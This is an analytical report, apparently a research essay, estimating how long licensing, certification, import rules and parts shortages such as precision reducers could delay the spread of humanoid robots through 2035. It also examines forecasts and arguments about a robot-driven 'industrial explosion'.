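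Low returns don't always explain why firms delay buying robots. ITIF quotes advisers in Michigan who say robots and smart sensors pay for themselves in 1.2 to 2 years at firms with 150 to 200 employees, and in 2 to 5 years at somewhat larger ones. But these firms chose to invest, and companies with poor prospects probably didn't.

Employers often blame a shortage of skilled workers. In a 2024 survey of more than 200 manufacturers, over 65% called recruiting and keeping staff their main challenge. Helper thinks low pay is as much to blame, since a quarter of American production workers earned less than $18 an hour that year. Germany has a larger supply of trained technicians because more than half of young people enter apprenticeships.

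The shortage of installers probably isn't limiting humanoids yet. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before (IFR 2026). In early 2026, makers were shipping humanoids at less than a tenth of that rate. But if production reached the 1.5 to 3 million a year that Epoch AI considers achievable after a surge in demand, installers would have to handle several times as many robots as they do now.

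### Robot density and Britain's low figure

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The figures below are from IFR for 2024, except Britain's, which may be for an earlier year. Britain's figure comes from the Manufacturing Technology Centre, a British research body, via Robotics & Automation News.

| Place | Robots per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 |
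| Singapore | 818 |
| Germany | 449 |
| Japan | 446 |
| United States | 307 |
| European Union | 231 |
| China | 166 |
| World | 132 |
| Britain | 104 |

The British study gives a world average robot density of 177, but Demaitre (2026) explains in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* that IFR has since lowered its figure because China published new employment data. China's density, previously given as 470 for 2023, fell because its 2 million robots are now divided among about 120 million workers, far more than the old figure implied.

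The revision also weakens a result from ITIF, which compared each country's robot density in 2022 with the density its wages would predict. The United States had 70% of the predicted number of robots, and China had 12.5 times the predicted number. If the new employment data lower China's 2022 density as much as they lowered its 2023 density, China had about four times the predicted number.

Neither Helper nor the British study measures how much of the difference comes from skills, finance or rules. The British study reports that 74% of small and medium-sized manufacturers have no robots, and attributes this to short-term funding, poor access to capital and fragmented support. A country's mix of industries also matters. IFR links South Korea's high robot density to its large electronics and car industries, the biggest buyers of robots.

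Safety rules probably explain little of the gap for factory arms. Germany has almost twice the EU's average robot density under the same machinery law as the rest of the EU, and Britain has less than half that average although it kept largely the same rules after leaving. Robot prices can't explain much either, because British and Korean factories can buy similar models. Industry mix, integration skills and access to finance are more likely causes, but these comparisons don't show their relative importance.

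### Do general-purpose robots avoid this work?

Humanoid makers argue that their robots need little installation because they fit buildings designed for people. This is partly true. A humanoid can use existing shelves and aisles, so the customer may not need to rebuild a conveyor or move a wall.

The best-known humanoid site, Flowery Branch, was already automated, and Digit works there inside a fenced area between mobile robots and a conveyor. GXO's two new sites will start with the same version of Digit and switch to the fence-free Digit 5 when it becomes available, which Nexithon Technologies expects at the end of 2027. GXO may therefore have to fence off work areas and remove the fences a year later.

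A robot with a human-like shape still requires software links, site risk assessments, training and trials. GXO and Apptronik have tested Apollo on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's facility and still plan trials in working warehouses.

Any saving on the building also has to outweigh the higher price of the robot. Suppose a $50,000 arm needs $100,000 of other equipment and installation, for a total of $150,000. A $100,000 humanoid that halves those other costs would bring the total to the same amount.

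The humanoid's advantage over the arm should be larger when the customer wants the robot to do a second job. Moving the arm could require new fixtures and fences, while the humanoid might need only new software, some training and another trial, provided it can handle the new objects. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, thinks businesses need better robot hands more than athletic humanoids (Brady, 2026, *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*).

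## Estimating the size of the gap

Some obstacles delay every robot, while others limit how many robots companies can build or sell. An estimate of the gap therefore needs two calculations, one for the months of delay and one for the shortfall in robots each year until 2035. Both depend partly on guesses, because nobody has published how long humanoids spend in certification or what share of the world's precision gears their makers can get.

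### How late the first hundred robots would be

Suppose a Japanese or German company has a humanoid that can already do the job, and an American warehouse wants a hundred of them to work near people. The table gives the length of each step in months.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Can begin when | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese licence for the magnets | 0 | 3 | 6 | the design is final | Waits in spring 2025; the high value is a guess |
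| Other parts and assembly | 4 | 6 | 9 | the magnets arrive | Guess |
| US import approval | 3 | 6 | 12 | the design is final | Drone approvals; the high value is a guess |
| Safety certification | 6 | 12 | 24 | the design is final | Guess that allows for the missing standard |
| Shipping | 1 | 1 | 2 | assembly and approvals end | Sea freight and customs |
| Installation and pilot | 5 | 5 | 12 | the robots arrive | 90-day pilot plus setup; Toyota's year-long trial |

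Done one after another, the steps would take 19 months in the low case, 33 in the middle case and 65 in the high case. But the maker can seek the magnets, the import approval and the safety certificate at the same time, so the pilot ends after 12, 18 and 38 months respectively. In all three cases, any delay in safety certification would delay the robots. In the middle case, the import approval could take twice as long without delaying them.

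Only part of this time counts as a deployment gap. Even with magnets in stock and no approvals to wait for, the maker would need about ten months to build, ship, install and pilot the robots. Subtracting those ten months leaves a gap of about 2, 8 or 28 months.

If the number of robots at work would otherwise double every year, and every later batch were equally late, these delays would reduce that number by 11%, 37% or 80%. The reduction would be smaller for a maker that sells one certified model for several years, because later batches would not have to wait for the certificate. A maker that releases a new model every year would face the wait each time.

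If a fence cut certification from 12 months to 6, the middle estimate of the total would fall only to 15 months, because shipping would then have to wait for parts.

A robot that works on public streets also needs a permit. In the clearest example, Waymo waited eight months for one. An equally long wait would add nothing to the middle case if the city reviewed the robot during certification, but it would raise the total to 26 months if the city started its review only after the robot was certified.

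Real projects, such as GXO's with Digit, have taken longer than 18 months, but that was partly because the companies were still improving the robot and finding out whether it was worth renting.

### What the sales forecasts require

The second calculation requires a demand figure, and the only ones available are sales forecasts. In September 2026 IDC predicted shipments of over 750,000 humanoids in 2030, about 50% more than in its previous forecast, according to IT之家. Smart Analytics Global expects nearly 60,000 in 2026 and up to 500,000 in 2030, TechRepublic reports.

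Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2035 is about 6.5 million humanoids and a market of $138 billion, according to *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site. The wording could mean 6.5 million in that year or in total by then. The yearly reading is probably right, because dividing the market by 6.5 million gives a believable price of about $21,000 per robot. *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says* (Gunn, 2026) reports that JPMorgan forecasts American production of 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids by 2030 and 1.5 million by 2035.

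Production would have to double about 4.8 times to grow from the 18,500 humanoids made in 2025 to 500,000 a year. That would take about 14 years if production doubled every three years, the average that Denain and Rivière found across all types of robot, and under five years if it doubled every year.

| Forecast | Robots a year | Doubling time required |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, world, 2030 | 500,000 | 13 months |
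| IDC, world, 2030 | 750,000 | 11 months |
| Goldman Sachs, world, 2035 | 6.5 million | 14 months |
| Bank of America, world, 2035 | 10 million | 13 months |
| JPMorgan, United States, 2030 | 300,000–400,000 | 7 months |

IDC's figure is almost certainly annual too. In April, IDC forecast over 510,000 robots by 2030, with growth of nearly 95% a year. At that rate, 18,500 robots would grow to about 520,000 in five years.

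The three-year average is a poor guide to a new product because it includes slow-growing factory arms. Humanoid shipments have already reached 50,000 a year, so they need only 3.3 more doublings to reach 500,000. The recent trend is no more reliable. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031, a projection Denain and Rivière themselves call speculative.

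JPMorgan's forecast for the United States looks the hardest to meet. Makers outside China were together shipping only about 2,500 humanoids a year in early 2026, and IDC doesn't expect American makers to reach mass production until the end of 2028.

### How many robots could be missing by 2035

The number of robots that reach customers each year is the smallest of three numbers: the number buyers want, the number import rules allow them to buy, and the number that can be built with the available parts. The gap is the number buyers want minus the number that reach them.

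Precision reducers set the limit on parts because they would probably run short before sensors, magnets or chips. The calculation leaves out Chinese export licences for robots because humanoid hardware is exempt. It also leaves out safety rules because the estimate of delay includes them.

| Input | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand in 2030 | 500,000 | 750,000 | 2.4 million |
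| Demand in 2035 | 1.4 million | 6.5 million | 10 million |
| Humanoids that reducers could supply in 2026 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly growth in reducers | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| American share of world demand | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| American sales lost to the import rule | Half of the middle case | 41% in 2027, 58% in 2030, none by 2035 | 41% in 2027, 58% from 2030 |

All three cases start from demand for 60,000 humanoids in 2026. In the low case, demand follows Smart Analytics Global's forecast until 2030 and then an older Goldman Sachs forecast. In the middle case, it follows IDC's forecast and then Goldman's new one. In the high case, it doubles every nine months until 2030 and then grows to Bank of America's figure.

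The estimate of reducer supply in 2026 depends on a guess about the share that other industries will keep, from 40% in the low case to 80% in the high case. The 44% growth rate comes from recent Chinese output, and nobody knows whether it can last nine more years. The American share of demand is also a guess. The losses from the import rule come from IDC's worst case. The middle case assumes that these losses disappear by 2035 because 1.5 million American robots, JPMorgan's figure, would cover American demand.

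The next table gives the results in thousands of robots a year. The first three columns of figures belong to the middle case.

| Year | Demand | Import rule allows | Reducers allow | Missing, middle case | Missing, low case | Missing, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 113 | 104 | 288 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| 2028 | 212 | 192 | 415 | 20 | 8 | 174 |
| 2029 | 399 | 357 | 597 | 42 | 15 | 661 |
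| 2030 | 750 | 663 | 860 | 87 | 29 | 1,989 |
| 2031 | 1,155 | 1,048 | 1,238 | 107 | 29 | 2,594 |
| 2032 | 1,779 | 1,655 | 1,783 | 124 | 26 | 3,376 |
| 2033 | 2,740 | 2,613 | 2,568 | 172 | 22 | 4,384 |
| 2034 | 4,220 | 4,123 | 3,698 | 523 | 13 | 5,680 |
| 2035 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 5,325 | 1,175 | 0 | 7,338 |

Over the nine years, sales fall short of demand by about 2.3 million robots (13% of demand) in the middle case, about 150,000 (2%) in the low case and about 26 million (76%) in the high case. In 2035, sales are about half a year behind demand in the middle case and nearly five years behind in the high case.

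In the middle case, the import rule limits the number of robots through 2032, and the supply of reducers limits it from 2033. Repealing the rule in 2034 would therefore add no robots that year, although it would change which countries got them.

To find the most important input, the next table changes one at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Missing robots, favourable value | Missing robots, unfavourable value |
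|---|---|---|
| Demand (low or high case) | 0.3 million | 18 million |
| Reducers for humanoids in 2026 (enough for 300,000 or 100,000) | 0.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Yearly growth in reducers (60% or 30%) | 0.6 million | 9.9 million |
| American import rule (none, or a 58% loss until 2035) | 1.9 million | 2.5 million |

The size of the gap depends most on demand, which depends mainly on how good and how cheap robots become. The gap will be small if humanoids stay mediocre and very large if they improve quickly, even if suppliers and governments behave the same way in both cases. The import rule affects the world total much less than demand does, although it matters a great deal to American buyers.

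The calculation probably overstates the gap in the high case. Suppliers would almost certainly grow faster than 44% a year if demand exceeded supply by millions of robots, and makers would redesign joints to need fewer reducers. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. The middle case, however, may understate demand, because forecasters predict actual sales and their figures already allow for some friction.

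### How long earlier machines took to spread

Useful machines have often taken decades to become common. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share reached about half around 1920, almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York.

A factory in the 1890s typically ran all its machines from one steam engine, through shafts and belts along the ceiling. Owners who just replaced the engine with a large motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor and arranging the floor around the flow of work, which often required a new building. Humanoids may avoid some of this delay because they fit existing aisles and shelves. But if the largest savings come from redesigning warehouses around robots, as Amazon did with its wheeled ones, that work could again delay the gains.

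Industrial robots are closer to capable robots in technology, but not in ability. General Motors installed one in New Jersey in 1961, and more than sixty years later only 8.3% of American manufacturing firms use any. For most of that time the arms could neither see nor adapt, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, attributes the slow spread of automation to the cost of this programming. If so, the history of factory arms mostly shows how long buyers wait for a better machine, and is weak evidence of how long licensing or shortages of parts such as gearboxes would delay capable robots.

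Growth also doesn't have to be steady. Denain and Rivière note that after a long plateau, sales of factory arms rose sharply again in the 2010s, when Chinese manufacturers began to buy them.

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries now get new technologies sooner than they used to, but that the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has grown. The same could easily happen with robots. Nearly every country might have a few humanoids by 2030, while most of the machines work in a handful of places.

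These lags are far longer than the eight months in the middle case because they also include years when the machine was too expensive, did too little or competed with old equipment that still worked. An estimate of the deployment gap should exclude these causes of delay, although a forecast of total robot use should account for them.

### Robots that build robots

Some researchers expect the physical obstacles to shrink once robots can do most factory work. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a loop in which robots build factories that make more robots. The research organisation Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, published it as a rough research note.

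Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold through better workers, better management and people moving from office jobs to manual ones. In the second, robots take over the physical work and reproduce as a group, with some making parts for the machines that make other machines. In the third, much later, very small machines might multiply within days or weeks.

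One of two estimates of the second stage's speed compares manufacturers' output with their capital. American manufacturers produced about $2.60 of value in 2022 for every $5.40 of physical capital they owned. If all of that value were new capital, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.

The other estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid that does the work of six people earning $40,000 each. It would earn back its price in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because the new robots would need new factories, and building those in a few weeks would be extremely expensive. They then shorten the estimate to about a year to account for cheap AI labour. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

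Robots of this kind could relieve several of the shortages in the middle and high cases by building reducer plants, running grinding machines at night and installing other robots. They could not approve export licences or ISO standards, although AI might speed up the paperwork. Denain and Rivière also expect using robots to make more robots to matter only after companies have deployed many capable robots, so it would do little for the first few waves of production.

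### How input-output tables produce yearly doubling

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has worked out the growth of a fully automated economy in more detail. Binder uses government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. For example, the entry for aircraft includes the aluminium used to make them. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns.

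Human labour normally limits how much of this output is worth reinvesting, since new factories need new workers. Binder assumes that robots and AI can do every job, so the economy can also produce its own workers. The calculation then looks for the fastest growth rate at which every industry still gets the inputs it needs. In symbols, it finds the largest *g* for which

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

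Here *x* lists each industry's output. *Ax* is the material that production uses up, *Dx* is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and *gBx* is the new equipment needed to grow at rate *g*. These uses take up all output, leaving nothing for consumption.

Suppose a one-product economy has $100 of machines, which produce another $100 of machines a year. $30 of that output goes on materials and $10 on replacing worn-out machines. The remaining $60 adds to the stock of machines, so the economy grows at a rate of 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months.

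The calculation in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder's technical account, uses 2017 American data on 398 industries. It assumes a $30,000 robot that works almost round the clock and replaces labour worth about $260,000 a year. With allowances for construction time and poorer ores, the modelled economy doubles every 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week its factories run. Doubling could take about two years if owners consume part of the output. Data from 18 rich countries give similar results.

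Today's humanoids fall far short of that robot. Agility charges about $100,000 a year for one that still works behind a fence. But the argument depends more on the assumption that machines can do all the work than on their price. Binder finds that even tenfold higher robot and computing costs would lengthen the doubling time only to just over two years.

The existing economy would also need time to shift production, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* measures the whole economy by its energy output, which takes about four years to double at first and much less time for later doublings. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year if factories run day and night. Binder considers this roughly consistent with Denain and Rivière's figure of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year in 2030 after a surge in demand.

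### Would heavy regulation stop it?

In its summary of an interview with Binder, Forethought says yearly doubling holds "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The technical papers support the claim about conservative assumptions better than the one about regulation. Part 1 allows one month for equipment and six months for buildings. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* reaches doubling times of four to eight months and includes a scenario with no regulatory waiting time.

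Part 3 also gives a simple formula for testing the claim. If new equipment starts work only after a wait of *L* years, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *r*e^(−*gL*), where *r* is the rate without any wait. With *r* = 0.8, close to Binder's central estimate before construction delays, the formula gives these results.

| Wait for every new machine and building | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
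| 1 year | 17 months |
| 2 years | 22 months |
| 5 years | 35 months |

Even if everything took five years to approve, an automated economy would therefore still have a doubling time of under three years. This supports Binder's view that waiting delays such growth but doesn't prevent it.

But some rules cap or ban robots outright. San Francisco allowed nine delivery robots in the whole city, and American dockworkers' contract bans fully automated port equipment until 2030. A fixed limit stops growth completely while it lasts, however quickly officials process applications. The claim about heavy regulation therefore holds for slow approvals but not for bans and quotas.

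Slow construction is a weaker objection, because Binder includes it and the result still holds. A stronger one may be that chip factories are so complex that extra money might not speed them up enough, as readers of part 1 argued. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but admitted not having studied the problem in detail.

Another objection is that the output of a few tasks may stay scarce. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Binder answers that if people had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people.

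Adding workers helps with tasks that people can learn. Former warehouse workers could train as safety assessors, for example, though this would take time. It doesn't help with decisions that only a government can make, such as whether China or the United States grants a licence.

A commenter on Moorhouse's (2026) podcast episode thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, because the tables show how fast machines could multiply if owners reinvested most of the output, but not whether governments and owners would choose to do so.

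### Does competition remove frictions?

Binder argues that governments would have little choice but to allow the robots. If one American state bans them, factories can move to another. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, China will soon have a much larger industrial base. With output doubling every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Even an agreement between the two countries would fail unless they could also stop every other country from using the robots.

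Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in an older review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They considered nine objections to the idea that AI could raise world economic growth to 30% a year or more. They saw about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century, and thought regulation was unlikely to prevent it. They expected AI rules to be more like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

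The main historical example is Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the bans.

The comparison with robots is only partly convincing. A smuggled spinning machine was useful because local craftsmen could copy it. A country that wants a million humanoids needs a steady supply of gears and magnets, in quantities too large to smuggle in luggage. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that limits on AI training weaken as software becomes more efficient, but more efficient software doesn't weaken customs controls on robots.

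Their review also predates the trade measures of 2025 and 2026, which are the best evidence against Binder's argument. Competition between governments created the frictions from China's magnet licences, the American chip rules and the ban on new foreign robots.

Competition has also weakened some of these rules. The US began exempting foreign drones within weeks of banning new models, and gave Intel a waiver to protect American chip production. The EU moved machinery out of the AI Act's high-risk rules. So far, governments have tended to relax rules that hurt their own industry and keep rules that hurt a rival's. If that continues, competition will speed up domestic approvals more than it will reopen trade.

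Some domestic limits may also last. American dockworkers have not accepted the machines that automated ports in other countries use, and California barred Waymo from freeways although other states had not. Competition would reliably overcome such resistance only if the profits from robots were much larger and more visible than they are today.

### Why the gap will differ between countries

China should have the shortest delay. A Chinese factory that buys a Chinese humanoid needs no magnet export licence, no American import approval and no sea freight. If certification there took six months, which is also a guess, the robots would finish their pilot after about 11 months, compared with 18 in the American example. China also builds new factories faster than most Western countries do.

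Morgan Stanley expects China's humanoid robot market to grow from $2 billion in 2026 to $15 billion in 2030, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, although government purchases may make up part of that demand.

American buyers face the widest range of outcomes. Under the import rule, they depend largely on domestic makers for new models. JPMorgan's minimum forecast for 2030 is 300,000 humanoids a year. If American companies built that many, with 22 reducers in each, they would need 6.6 million reducers a year, nearly twice what the Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems can make in 2026.

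European buyers can still choose among Chinese, American and local robots. Their delay is more likely to come from the new machinery rules and the missing safety standard. Under the assumptions above, their total delay would also be about 18 months. They should have a smaller shortfall of robots than Americans unless China restricts exports of humanoids, as it has for large robot dogs.

Many poorer countries will use few robots without having much of a deployment gap. A factory that pays workers $3 an hour has no reason to rent a robot for $25 an hour. Removing every licensing requirement and supply shortage would change little there until robots became much cheaper.

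In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage that could let a country win the race to build robots even if it lost the race to advanced AI. China's fast construction fits that idea, but its nearby suppliers and experience in mass production probably matter at least as much as its form of government. Other authoritarian countries also have no comparable robot industry.

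### What a delay gives governments, and what it costs

A delay gives a government time to prepare for lost jobs and tax revenue. The middle case, a delay of eight months, gives it very little time. Many legislatures need longer than that to pass a major law, and standards bodies have already worked much longer on a standard for balancing robots. The high case, a delay of two to five years, would allow more preparation.

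Retirement rates can be used to estimate how much a delay would help workers. If people work for about 45 years, roughly 2% of an occupation retires each year. A two-year delay would let employers cut about 4% of the occupation's jobs without dismissing anyone, and a five-year delay about 11%. That would help in a trade that shrinks slowly, but not in one where robots replace half the workers within a few years.

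The time is also useful only if governments know they have it. Officials get some warning before a shortage of reducers ends, because they can count new plants and estimate when supply will catch up. They get less warning before an import ban ends, because a government can lift it overnight. Makers may by then have several improved models ready to sell, so a country that relied on the ban to protect jobs could face several years of change at once.

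Early effects may also mislead. Binder expects that a rush to build automated factories will at first raise the price of machinery and draw more people into construction and manufacturing. A government that waited for unemployment to rise before acting might start several years late.

If each robot would save its user $10 an hour over 4,000 hours a year, keeping 100,000 robots out of use for a year would cost $4 billion. That assumed saving is invented but modest. Where robots are safer than people, as Waymo's cars appear to be on city streets, delay also leads to more injuries.

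For governments that see robots as a source of military strength, the worst effect of a delay would be falling behind a rival. At today's scale, an eight-month lag in humanoids has no military importance. But if robots could build more robots and output doubled every year, a country that started eight months late would produce 37% less than an otherwise equal country that started on time. Binder also warns that a state whose machines supply its revenue and its army would depend less on its citizens, who could then lose political influence. Governments would need to settle who owns and taxes the robots before then, while much of their revenue still comes from taxing wages.
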